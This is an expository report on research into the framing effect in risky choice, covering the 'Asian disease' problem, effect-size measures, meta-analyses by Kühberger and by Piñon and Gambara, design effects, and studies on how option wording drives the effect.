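# Replication and meta-analysis of the framing effect

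## The disease problem and how the size of a framing effect is measured

A framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice that comes from the wording of a problem when the facts stay the same. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s, mostly with short questionnaires on which one group reads about what people stand to gain and another about what they stand to lose. In the best-known result, readers of the gain version tend to choose a certain outcome, while readers of the loss version tend to gamble. The result spread to economics, philosophy and linguistics, where it became a stock example of human irrationality. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, the psychologist Kühberger (2023) accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is a mistake to call it irrational.

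### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of the framing effect is a question that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, put to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Much of the literature calls this the "Asian disease" problem; this report uses the shorter "disease problem". One group of students chose between programmes A and B, and another chose between C and D. The percentages are the shares who chose each programme.

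| | Gain frame (152 people) | Loss frame (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | A: 200 people will be saved (72%) | C: 400 people will die (22%) |
| Risky option | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be (28%) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

The two columns describe the same pair of programmes. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D both give a one-third chance that everyone lives and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. All four programmes save an average of 200 people, so the sure and risky options differ only in their risk. Yet the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

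The match between A and C depends on how people read the numbers. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, describe an earlier experiment in which the usual effect appeared only among participants who took "200" to mean "at least 200". On that reading A and C are not equivalent, because at least 200 people being saved is a better outcome than at least 400 dying. Each sure option also states only half of its outcome, and the experiments in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* link part of the effect to that omission.

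If the options do match, the result breaks a rule that economists and philosophers call description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." This rule underlies expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and recommends the option with the highest total. A preference for A over B is consistent with that theory, since a person may reasonably care more about the first 200 lives than about the next 200. But the same person should then prefer C to D, and no single utility function over the number of survivors fits both majorities. Theorists had already loosened other axioms to fit how people actually choose. Some gave up transitivity, the requirement that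 someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, but theorists kept invariance, mostly without stating it.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. The curve they fitted in 1992 raises the amount to the power 0.88. By that curve, saving 200 lives is worth 38% as much as saving 600, so it is better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 400 lives is 70% as bad as losing 600, so it is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. People would therefore choose the sure gain and the risky loss. The margins are small, but in the theory people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

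### Three kinds of framing

The disease problem is one of several kinds of framing task, and the others measure different things. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) divided framing tasks into three types that most later authors have kept.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a risky one, and the experimenter describes the outcomes as either gains or losses. The disease problem is the standard example. In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one property of one thing positively or negatively, and people rate it rather than choose between risks. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". In goal framing, the message is meant to persuade. A seatbelt campaign can stress the benefit of wearing a seatbelt or the danger of not wearing one, and the researcher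 tests which message persuades more people. Sher and McKenzie use these examples in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*.

A positive result therefore means a shift in risk preference for risky-choice framing, a more favourable rating for attribute framing, and a more persuasive message for goal framing. Prospect theory in its usual form applies only to risky-choice framing, because it deals with probabilities and tasks such as rating beef involve none. An average across all three types would be hard to interpret. Kühberger finds the evidence strong for risky-choice framing, thinner but mostly positive for attribute framing, and inconsistent for goal framing.

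Outside psychology, "framing" often has an even looser meaning. A speaker can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on the budget, and the two presentations bring up different considerations. Researchers call this emphasis framing. Kühberger cites a count in which it accounted for about 60% of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, compared with roughly 20% for framing with equivalent descriptions. Description invariance does not apply to emphasis framing, because the descriptions are not assumed to be equivalent.

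### From percentages to Cohen's d

A difference of 50 percentage points describes the 1981 result well, but it is hard to compare with the result of a study that used a seven-point preference scale. To make such comparisons, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation.

A choice between two programmes has no obvious standard deviation, so the usual route goes through a correlation. Score the sure option as 1 and the gamble as 0, score the gain frame as 1 and the loss frame as 0, and correlate the two columns of numbers. With groups of equal size,

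r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄))),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the sure option in each frame and p̄ is their average. For the 1981 study p₁ is 0.72, p₂ is 0.22 and p̄ is 0.47, which makes r about 0.50. (The two groups differed by three people, too few to matter.) The correlation then converts to d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = (2 × 0.50) / √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.15.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, report an effect size of 1.13 for the same data, a difference small enough to come from the choice of formula. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.89 to 1.37, because the original study had about 150 people per frame. That was enough to establish that the effect was large, but not to measure its size very precisely.

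Their own replication, with more than 6,000 people, found d = 0.60. Converting this back to a correlation with r = d / √(d² + 4) gives about 0.29. Squared, this means the frame accounts for some 8% of the variance in choices, which sounds like very little. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, proposed a more readable translation, which adds half of r to 50% for one group and subtracts it from 50% for the other. A d of 0.60 then corresponds to roughly 64% choosing the sure option under gains and 36% under losses, which makes the effect look considerable. The 1981 effect is still much larger, at 75% and 25% on the same display.

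The display assumes that the two percentages are equally far above and below 50%. When they are not, according to Thompson and Schumacker (1997), it badly distorts the effect. The 1981 percentages are nearly symmetrical, but many others are not, and then it is unclear what should count as a framing effect.

### A difference or a reversal

Kühberger illustrates this with a small invented experiment. In it, 10 of the 30 people who read the gain frame (33%) take the sure option, compared with 3 of another 30 who read the loss frame (10%).

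One way to test for a framing effect is to compare the two frames directly, which Kühberger calls the unidirectional test. The difference here gives a chi-square of 4.81 and a p-value of 0.029, which means that if the frames had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. That is below the customary threshold of 5 in 100, so the result counts as a framing effect, with people gambling more when they read about losses.

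The bidirectional test is stricter because it requires a majority for the sure option under gains and a majority for the gamble under losses. In the loss frame, 27 of 30 people gambled (p < 0.0001), which meets the second requirement. The first is not met, because 20 of 30 people also gambled in the gain frame, though that majority is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.068). The same sixty answers therefore show a significant framing effect on the less strict test but meet only one of the two requirements of the bidirectional test.

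Cohen's d does not capture any of this. The invented experiment has an r of 0.28 and a d of 0.59, and Rosenthal's display would convert it to 64% against 36%, as if the majority had reversed. The opposite imbalance is just as possible. Mandel and Kapler imagine a large study in which 90% take the sure option in the gain frame and 75% still take it in the loss frame. By the formulas above, d is about 0.40, a respectable figure, even though three quarters of the people in the loss frame chose contrary to prospect theory's prediction.

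The right test depends on the claim. Description invariance allows no difference between the frames, so the unidirectional test is enough to show a violation. Prospect theory, as Tversky and Kahneman applied it to the disease problem, predicts risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses, and evidence for that prediction has to include the reversal. A study can therefore show a violation of description invariance without supporting prospect theory.

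Even the 50% line is disputable, because expected utility theory does not require people to be indifferent between options with the same average outcome, and so does not really predict an even split. Kühberger points out that prospect theory contains no account of error. Taken literally, it implies that everyone should choose the sure option when outcomes are framed as gains and the risky option when they are framed as losses. The 1981 percentages differ significantly from that prediction too.

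The percentages also don't show how many individuals the wording would sway. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one frame, so no one's choices can be compared across frames. If the two groups in 1981 were alike, between 50% and 72% of participants would have taken the sure option under gains and the gamble under losses. A more precise estimate requires a within-subjects design, in which each participant answers both versions, but participants may then notice the resemblance and try to be consistent.

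### What a meta-analysis averages

Hundreds of studies have followed the 1981 article, and their results vary. A meta-analysis converts each result to a common scale such as d and takes an average that gives more weight to larger or more precise studies. Suppose one study of 900 people finds d = 0.20 and another of 100 people finds d = 0.80. The plain average is 0.50, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.26, because nine tenths of the participants were in the larger study. Kühberger reviews pooled estimates for framing that range from about 0.3 to 0.6, depending on which studies the analyst includes and how the analyst treats them.

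Study results vary around the average partly by chance, especially when samples are small. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond what chance would produce. The usual test statistic, Q, is the sum of the studies' squared distances from the average, each weighted by the study's precision. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about the number of studies minus one. I² is the excess over that number as a share of Q. For example, with 36 studies and a Q of 70, I² is (70 − 35)/70, or 50%.

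When heterogeneity is high, the average effect can be correct but may not describe any individual study. A pooled d of 0.40 could come from studies that all found about 0.40, or from a set in which half found no effect and half found 0.80. The sensible next step is to look for moderators, which are features of the task, sample or procedure that separate the large effects from the small ones.

Publication bias is a worse problem, because it pushes the average in one direction. Journals have tended to publish significant results rather than null ones. With 30 people per frame, a difference in choices is significant only if d is at least about 0.52. If journals published only significant studies of that size, the published average would exceed 0.52 even if the true effect were 0.20. With 300 people per frame, the threshold drops to about 0.16 and the distortion mostly goes away. Statisticians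 have several methods for estimating what is missing and adjusting the average, but they disagree about which to trust.

Correcting for publication bias can change the estimated effect a lot. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants, covers a related literature in which researchers put moral questions in positive or negative terms. The average effect across between-subjects designs was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after the correction.

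## The meta-analyses of 1998 and 2005

*The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) was the first comprehensive meta-analysis of framing and risk. Kühberger calculated 230 effect sizes from 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants. The average difference between the two frames, weighted by sample size, was d = 0.31, about a quarter of the 1981 effect. On Rosenthal's display, this corresponds to 58% choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 42% in the loss frame.

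### Reference points and salience

Part of the gap comes from the range of studies in the pool. Kühberger mainly distinguished studies by what the wording changed. In some, it shifted the reference point from which people count gains and losses. In the disease problem, for example, "saved" prompts readers to start from 600 deaths, so that each survivor is a gain, while "die" prompts them to start from 600 living people, so that each death is a loss. The experiments in *Reference-Point Theory* use the two versions to set people's reference points.

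In other studies, the wording only made good or bad outcomes more salient. Levin and colleagues call this goal framing. For example, women might read in a leaflet that a mammogram raises their chance of finding a tumour, or that going without one lowers it. Neither version offers a choice between a sure and a risky option with the same average outcome, and neither seems likely to shift the reader's starting point.

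Prospect theory makes a clear prediction for the disease problem, but its prediction for the leaflet depends on which act is treated as risky. Having the mammogram is risky because it may bring bad news, and skipping it is risky because a tumour may grow. If the loss leaflet persuades more women to attend, an analyst who treats attending as the gamble will record a positive framing effect, and one who treats skipping as the gamble will record a negative effect.

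Mixing the two sorts of study lowers the average effect. If 140 of the 230 effects had averaged 0.50 and the other 90 had averaged zero, the overall mean would have been 0.30, which describes neither group. The numbers are invented, but the resulting mean is close to the real one. Kühberger concluded that framing was a reliable phenomenon and that researchers should keep salience studies apart from reference-point studies.

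How people answered was the other feature he ranked as most important, that is, whether they chose between options or rated them. Several more made some difference:

- whether one option was certain, or both were risky to different degrees
- whether the problem contained one risky event or several
- whether the wording spoke of gains and losses or used terms particular to the task
- whether each participant saw one frame or both
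- the subject of the problem, such as health or money

Students responded much like people from the population that a problem concerned, which is reassuring because this literature relies so heavily on students. Groups also responded much like individuals.

### Disease-type problems on their own

A year later, *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner, 1999) restricted the analysis to problems built like the disease problem. Across more than 40 studies, 63% of choices in the gain frame went to the sure option, compared with 41% in the loss frame. The difference of 22 percentage points, a d of about 0.45, is less than half the original 50. The majority preference still reversed, as prospect theory predicts, with 59% of choices in the loss frame going to the gamble.

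The 1999 article also dealt with a confound in the task. When the wording changes from lives saved to deaths, the number in the sure option rises from 200 to 400, and the chance of the large outcome (all 600 saved, or all 600 dead) rises from one third to two thirds. Some of the apparent framing effect might therefore be a response to these amounts or probabilities. Another consideration is reflection, a change from real gains to real losses, such as from winning $100 to losing $100, whereas framing changes only the description.

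People avoided risk more as the payoffs grew, and higher probabilities made them more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble on losses. Their preferences also depended on whether the stakes were lives or money and property. But the frame explained more of the variance than any of these factors. Kühberger and colleagues confirmed the findings in a new experiment.

The 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that when probabilities are low, people will gamble on gains and play safe on losses, the reverse of the usual pattern. The 1999 data, as Kühberger later summarised them, showed a framing effect but no such reversal, so the theory's account of probabilities only partly fitted the effect.

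### Piñon and Gambara's three averages

Piñon and Gambara's (2005) *A meta-analytic review of framing effect* was the next meta-analysis, and it started where the 1998 data ended. They searched for experiments with adults published between 1997 and 2003 and found 51 papers, with 151 effect sizes and 13,343 participants. They thought the variety of tasks in Kühberger's pool of studies had biased his results, so they calculated a separate average for each of the three types of framing.

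| | Risky-choice framing | Attribute framing | Goal framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| Weighted mean d | 0.437 | 0.260 | 0.444 |
| Unweighted mean d | 0.404 | 0.395 | 0.540 |
| Lowest and highest d | −0.77 and 1.52 | −0.60 and 2.03 | 0.05 and 1.53 |
| Share below zero | 23% | 27% | 0% |
| Q (degrees of freedom) | 492.52 (86) | 180.03 (29) | 48.79 (33) |
| I², calculated from Q | 83% | 84% | 32% |

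The risky-choice average is well above 0.31. It is close to the 0.45 implied by the 1999 percentages because 72 of the 87 effects came from the disease problem, and those 72 averaged 0.43. The two research groups agree once the salience studies are excluded.

The two meta-analyses agree on the average effect, but the studies behind it vary a great deal. Q was 492.52, against the 86 or so expected by chance, so I² is (492.52 − 86)/492.52, or about 83%. Nearly a quarter of the effects were opposite to the predicted direction. The variation is about as large among the 72 effects from the disease problem, even though those studies nominally posed the same question. Their Q was 430.35, which gives an I² of just over 83%.

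Heterogeneity on this scale also makes the published confidence interval, 0.39 to 0.48, too narrow. Piñon and Gambara used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and differ only by chance. A cruder calculation from the spread of the 87 results, which have a standard deviation of 0.494, gives an interval of 0.30 to 0.51 for the unweighted mean. Even that interval is probably too narrow, since many papers contributed more than one effect.

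Some of the variation could be traced to features of the studies. Those that showed both frames to the same people found much smaller effects. The average effect was 0.45 for problems with a single risky option and 0.14 for those with several. Studies from political science averaged 0.71, those from economics 0.46 and those from psychology 0.38. Six effects from problems about social matters averaged almost exactly zero. Choices produced larger effects than ratings, as in 1998, but this time the difference was not significant. Groups showed a larger effect than individuals (0.72 against 0.42), which contradicts the 1998 result, though only four effects came from groups.

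The effect was also larger in samples with more women, and this variable alone accounted for 19% of the variance between studies. This is weak evidence that women are more susceptible, because the comparison is between whole samples, which also differed in other ways, and gender was not reported for about two thirds of the samples in politics and economics. A regression with gender and seven other features explained 29% of the variance in risky-choice effects.

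### The 12,377 missing studies

Only two of the 51 papers were unpublished, so the averages were vulnerable to publication bias. Piñon and Gambara addressed this by calculating a fail-safe number, a method Rosenthal proposed in 1979. It gives the number of missing studies, with an average result of zero, that would make the combined result non-significant. For risky-choice framing the number was 12,377, far more failed experiments than psychologists are likely to have left unpublished.

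The number follows from a short calculation. Each study's result is expressed as a z-score, which is its distance from zero in standard errors. The combined Z is the sum of these scores divided by the square root of the number of studies, and for the 87 effects it was 19.63. Adding N null studies leaves the sum alone but increases the count, so Z falls to 19.63 × √87 / √(87 + N). Setting this equal to 1.64, the one-sided threshold for significance, gives

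N = 87 × (19.63 / 1.64)² − 87 ≈ 12,377.

The first weakness is that the calculation concerns significance, while a meta-analysis is supposed to estimate the effect's size. Only 87 null studies of typical precision, one for each effect in the set, would halve the average from 0.44 to 0.22.

The second weakness is the assumption that the missing studies average zero. Suppose framing had no effect and journals printed only the significant positive results. The remaining, unpublished studies would then average slightly below zero, at a z of about −0.11. Using that average instead of zero reduces the number of missing studies needed from 12,377 to roughly 1,150. That is still a lot of studies, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that the effect is imaginary, but a figure that drops by 90% after such a modest correction is a weak safeguard.

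Publication bias inflates small studies most, so if it were present, giving more weight to precise studies should lower the average effect. In the table, the average for risky-choice framing instead rose slightly, from 0.404 to 0.437. A reanalysis in 2018 with a newer method also found no sign of inflation.

### Goal framing without a direction

The 2005 effect sizes for goal framing (0.444) and risky-choice framing (0.437) are not comparable, although they are nearly equal. For risky-choice framing, Piñon and Gambara counted an effect as positive if people were more cautious with gains and as negative if they were more cautious with losses. For goal framing, they counted any difference between the messages as positive, whichever message had persuaded more people, so no effect could fall below zero.

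Removing the signs from effect sizes hides disagreement between studies about which message works better. If half the studies found the gain message better by 0.40 and the other half found the loss message better by 0.40, the true average would be zero, but the unsigned average would be 0.40. The modest I² of 32% is misleading for the same reason, since results of +0.40 and −0.40 become identical without their signs.

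Chance also raises the average. The review had about 88 participants per effect size. In studies of that size, two equally persuasive messages would still appear to differ by 0.17 on average, because no two groups of people are the same. A difference would need to reach about 0.42 to be significant, so journals that favoured significant results in either direction could produce an average like 0.444 even if the true differences were very small. The figure shows that gain and loss messages often had different effects in the published studies, but an advertiser or a health ministry can't use it to choose between them.

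Later meta-analyses found effects in the same direction, but much smaller. O'Keefe and Jensen published two, in 2008 and 2009, and Kühberger puts the differences they found at about d = 0.10. He also cites a 2022 review by Florence and colleagues of messages about sustainable consumption, in which 12 studies favoured positive framing and 10 negative. In 2021, Ainiwaer and colleagues reviewed 24 randomised trials on cancer. Loss messages somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run, but framing did not affect attitudes or intentions.

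The preprint *Effects of Positive-Negative Message Framing on Health-Related Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* has the largest collection, with 1,027 effect sizes from 350 studies in 72 countries. Negative messages were slightly better at encouraging people to get checked for illness, by g = 0.08 (g is Cohen's d with a small-sample correction), or 52% against 48% on Rosenthal's display. There was only tentative evidence that positive messages were better at encouraging people to prevent illness.

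Culture made more difference than the type of behaviour. Loss messages did better by 0.28 to 0.29 among people from non-Western, collectivist or survival-oriented cultures, while there was tentative evidence of a 0.09 advantage for gain messages in Western and individualist ones. If that pattern holds, the average is near zero partly because opposite effects cancel out. That would also explain how a review that ignored the direction of effects could report a much larger effect than reviews that took direction into account.

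*Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, a meta-analysis by Nabi and colleagues with 5,772 participants, found that gain messages produced more positive emotion (d = 0.31) and loss messages more negative emotion (d = 0.22). Positive emotion made gain messages more persuasive. Both kinds of message may well persuade through emotion, in which case neither needs to be more persuasive than the other.

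### Attribute framing since 2005

Attribute framing had the lowest average effect in the 2005 meta-analysis. The signs of its effects were meaningful, with a positive effect indicating a better rating for the positive description. Giving more weight to precise studies lowered the mean from 0.395 to 0.260, so larger studies tended to find smaller effects. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. The 22 effects from economics averaged 0.42, while the four from psychology averaged −0.25, a result that surprised Piñon and Gambara but rests on too few studies to interpret.

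Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014), in *When not to accentuate the positive*, pooled 107 articles to find out when attribute framing works best. They started from construal level theory, which holds that people think abstractly about distant events and concretely about near ones. On their account, the framing effect depends on more than whether a label is positive or negative. It was strongest when the description prompted abstract thinking about a distant event or concrete thinking about a near one, and a follow-up experiment supported this.

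*The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food* (Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct estimate for food. It combined 25 articles and found that positive descriptions produced more favorable responses overall. Kühberger gives the average effect as d = 0.47, with a large effect on attitudes toward the food (0.82) and almost none on intentions to buy or eat it (0.05).

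The overall figure deserves little weight because I² was 98.2%. One likely reason for such high heterogeneity is the loose definition of attribute framing. The pool includes the classic comparison of lean with fat, where both labels state the same fact, but also studies that described the advantages of junk food to one group and the disadvantages to another, or the benefits and the risks of nanotechnology. Those are different facts, so a person who responds to them differently has not violated description invariance.

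Recent experiments on medicines avoid some of these problems. *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* reports two preregistered studies of allergy drugs. The researchers had filed their plans in advance, so they could not easily hide an inconvenient result. Positive wording had large effects on how effective people thought the drugs were, on their attitudes and on how certain they felt, for both branded and generic products.

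All of these outcomes are opinions about a description. Dolgopolova and colleagues wanted to include studies of actual behaviour but found none. Effects on behaviour may be smaller, since work Kühberger cites from 2023 found that the attribute framing effect shrank or vanished once people had consumed the product.

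## How study design and wording change the effect

Eight study features together explained only 29% of the variance in the 2005 risky-choice data. Researchers have since looked more closely at whether each person sees one frame or both and at exactly what the options state, which are two likely sources of the remaining variance.

### One frame or both

In the 2005 data, 72 effects from between-subjects studies averaged d = 0.50, while 15 from within-subjects studies averaged d = 0.18. People in within-subjects studies read both versions of the question, so they may try to be consistent, or they may repeat their earlier answer because the second question looks familiar.

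These averages can't show that design caused the difference, because nobody assigned studies to designs at random. Researchers who showed each person both frames may also have chosen different problems, stakes or response scales. Design may well change the average effect, but it explains little of the heterogeneity. The split between designs accounts for only 31.6 of the total Q of 492.5, or 6%, and results from the within-subjects studies were even less consistent with one another than results from the other studies (I² of about 90%).

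Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, compared between-subjects and within-subjects designs more fairly by using one sample for both. They gave 89 students at Wichita State University both versions of the disease problem in random order. The first answers alone form a between-subjects experiment, in which 76% chose the sure option under gains and 27% under losses. With all the answers included, the figures were 62% and 34%. The gap fell from nearly 50 percentage points to 28 because it was much smaller in the second answers.

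| Chose the sure option | As first answer | As second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 34 of 45 (76%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Loss frame | 12 of 44 (27%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

The gap between frames was only 8 points among second answers. Students who saw the gain frame first went from 76% to 40% in the loss frame, and those who saw the loss frame first went from 27% to 48% in the gain frame. Both groups moved in the predicted direction, but their first answers seem to have limited how far they moved. Lambdin and Shaffer stressed that the majority preference reversed in both analyses, and their conclusion that the designs may be more interchangeable than many researchers think is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

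Most students could not tell what the experiment was testing. When Lambdin and Shaffer showed both versions to 72 other students and asked what the researcher hoped to find, 32% gave an acceptable answer, even with lenient marking. Researchers often try to hide the connection between the frames with filler questions or a delay. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested such measures in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. They could measure the effect without these measures and found no convincing evidence that using them was worthwhile.

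A French experiment with money also found a smaller effect when people saw both frames. Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, told 96 students that they had €50 and asked them to choose between keeping part of it for sure and gambling to keep it all. The sure option read, for example, "you keep 15€" or "you lose 35€". On the first trial, when each student had seen only one frame, 60% gambled in the loss frame and 38% in the gain frame, a gap of 22 points. Across all four trials, which included both frames, the gap was 17 points. The effect shrank in trials with a 70% chance of keeping the money, where the gap fell from 50 points to 31. With a 30% chance, there was no significant framing effect on the first trial or across all four.

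The difference between two groups gives a minimum for the share of people whom the wording would sway, but only a within-subjects study can identify them. In the Wichita sample, 25 more students took the sure option under gains than under losses, so at least 25 of the 89 switched in the predicted direction, and the answer sheets would show which students switched. Some switches are unrelated to the frame, because a person who is nearly indifferent may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Switches in the opposite direction give some idea of how often that happens.

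Carry-over from the first answer has the opposite effect, hiding people who would have followed the frame if they had seen only one. Neither design therefore gives an accurate count of susceptible people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately measure the extent of moral framing effects or settle whether these effects make moral judgments unreliable.

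### The missing half of the sure option

The disease problem describes both possible outcomes of the risky option but only part of the sure option's outcome. The gain frame omits the 400 people who will not be saved, and the loss frame omits the 200 who will survive. The frames therefore differ in which part of the sure outcome people read about, as well as in the words "saved" and "die".

Researchers can test whether the sure option's incomplete description matters by stating what happens to all 600 people. Kühberger describes a 2001 study in which Druckman worded the sure option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. But this wording contains both frames, so it leaves little difference in framing to produce an effect. A better test keeps the vocabulary of each frame, with "200 saved and 400 not saved" in one and "200 do not die and 400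 die" in the other. Several small studies did this, including work by Kühberger and by Mandel, and typically found no effect.

Researchers can also remove the imbalance by shortening the risky option. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) tested this with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany, using four environmental problems, such as a kidney disease threatening 12 species of fish. The sure option was incomplete in every version. Some participants read the usual risky option, some read only the chance of the large outcome (all 12 species surviving, or all 12 dying), and others read only the chance of the zero outcome (none surviving, or none dying). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China, using translations of the original materials. The percentages are the shares of participants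 who chose the risky option.

| The risky option states | 2010, gain frame | 2010, loss frame | 2021, gain frame | 2021, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the large outcome | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero outcome | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

In both studies, removing the zero outcome eliminated the effect and removing the large outcome increased it. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments with about 900 people each. In one, they set the chance of success at 25%, 47% or 72%. In the other, they made the gamble worth about 20% less or 20% more, on average, than the sure option. This change in value had no significant effect on how often people gambled.

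These results are hard to reconcile with prospect theory, which assigns a value of zero to an outcome of zero, so deleting "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" should change nothing. A defender can reply that the theory doesn't specify what people infer from an incomplete description. In that case the results don't refute the theory outright, but it can't explain the largest differences in the table.

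Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd developed, is one of three other accounts that explain these results better. It holds that people reduce numbers to a simple gist. In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some will be saved or none will", so the possibility of "none" counts against the gamble. In the loss frame, the possibility that "none will die" counts in its favour. When the wording omits the zero outcome, both options reduce to "some", and the gist gives people no reason to prefer either.

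In Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account, choices depend on whether each option's description is good, bad or mixed. The standard sure gain is purely good and the sure loss purely bad, while the gamble is mixed in both frames. People choose the good option over the mixed one, and the mixed option over the bad one.

According to the lower-bounding hypothesis, the effect occurs because people read "200" as "at least 200". On that reading, the two sure options are not equivalent, so a person who prefers only the first has not violated description invariance.

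The sharpest exchange has been over that last account. Mandel (2014) reported that the effect vanished when the options gave exact numbers. Simmons and Nelson replied in a blog post, describing the effect in its title as "robust to precise wording", and Mandel answered that they had not refuted him. Another group, led by Chick, trained participants to fill in the missing halves themselves and found that the framing effect persisted. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reads this literature as showing that uneven ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

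### Testing every combination

Most of these studies compared only a few wordings. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested every combination of descriptions that mention an option's good side, its bad side or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations in each frame, or 18 in total. They assigned each of 1,427 participants to one combination and gave them four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

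Their model scores a description +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's score minus the sure option's score gives the pull toward gambling. The predicted framing effect is the pull in the loss frame minus the pull in the gain frame, divided by two. In the standard problem, the pull is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain frame and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss frame, so the predicted effect is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. If the descriptions of both options mention both sides, every score is 0 and the model predicts no effect.

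The model predicted the choices well but did not account for all of the framing effect. When both options were complete, the effect was about half the standard size. This result came from only 97 people and contradicted the earlier studies, so DeKay ran the experiment again with 1,697 American adults, chosen to resemble the population on most census measures. This time 477 people read complete options. DeKay also varied which option came first, since the earlier experiment had always listed the sure option first. The table shows the share of people who gambled in five of the comparisons.

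| Wording | Predicted effect | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 0 | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Standard sure option; gamble states only the large outcome | 0 | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Standard sure option; gamble states only the zero outcome | 2 | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Sure option states only "400 not saved" or "200 do not die"; gamble complete | −1 | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |

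Wording can therefore triple the framing effect or reverse it. Describing both options completely reduced the effect by more than half but did not eliminate it. By the formulas in the first section, d was about 0.51 with the standard wording and about 0.22 with complete options. The smaller effect was statistically significant whichever option came first, and in three of the four problems.

If the true d is 0.22, the earlier null results are less puzzling. Those studies typically had fewer than 100 people reading complete options, and a study with 50 people per frame and one choice each would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Their participants and procedures also differed. Most took place outside the United States, and one used videos of balls rolling down tracks.

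DeKay's data are better evidence against description invariance than for prospect theory. With the standard wording, fewer than half of participants gambled in the loss frame, so the majority preference did not reverse. Of the five wordings in the table, only the one that described the gamble by its zero outcome alone produced a reversal.

### What still divides the two sides

Both sides now agree that the mismatch in the descriptions accounts for much of the standard effect, but they disagree about what produces the rest. DeKay suggests that people treat "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved", because the first implies that some people survive. In a revised version of the model, such a statement about the sure option scores −0.23 instead of −1. A fully described sure option then scores 0.39 under gains, the average of +1 and −0.23, and −0.39 under losses.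 This makes it mildly attractive under gains and mildly unattractive under losses, which would produce a small framing effect.

The revised model removed the unexplained effect. However, DeKay had not preregistered the model and estimated its extra parameter from the same data the model was meant to explain, so a good fit was expected. The same parameter value also removed the unexplained effect in the two samples from 2024, which is more persuasive.

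These results are harder to explain with the lower-bounding hypothesis. The effect persisted even when the options were described completely, so that the numbers could not be read as "at least". The wording of the gamble also influenced choices nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option. The hypothesis implies the reverse, because Mandel had found that people are less likely to read "at least" into an incompletely described gamble than into an incompletely described sure option.

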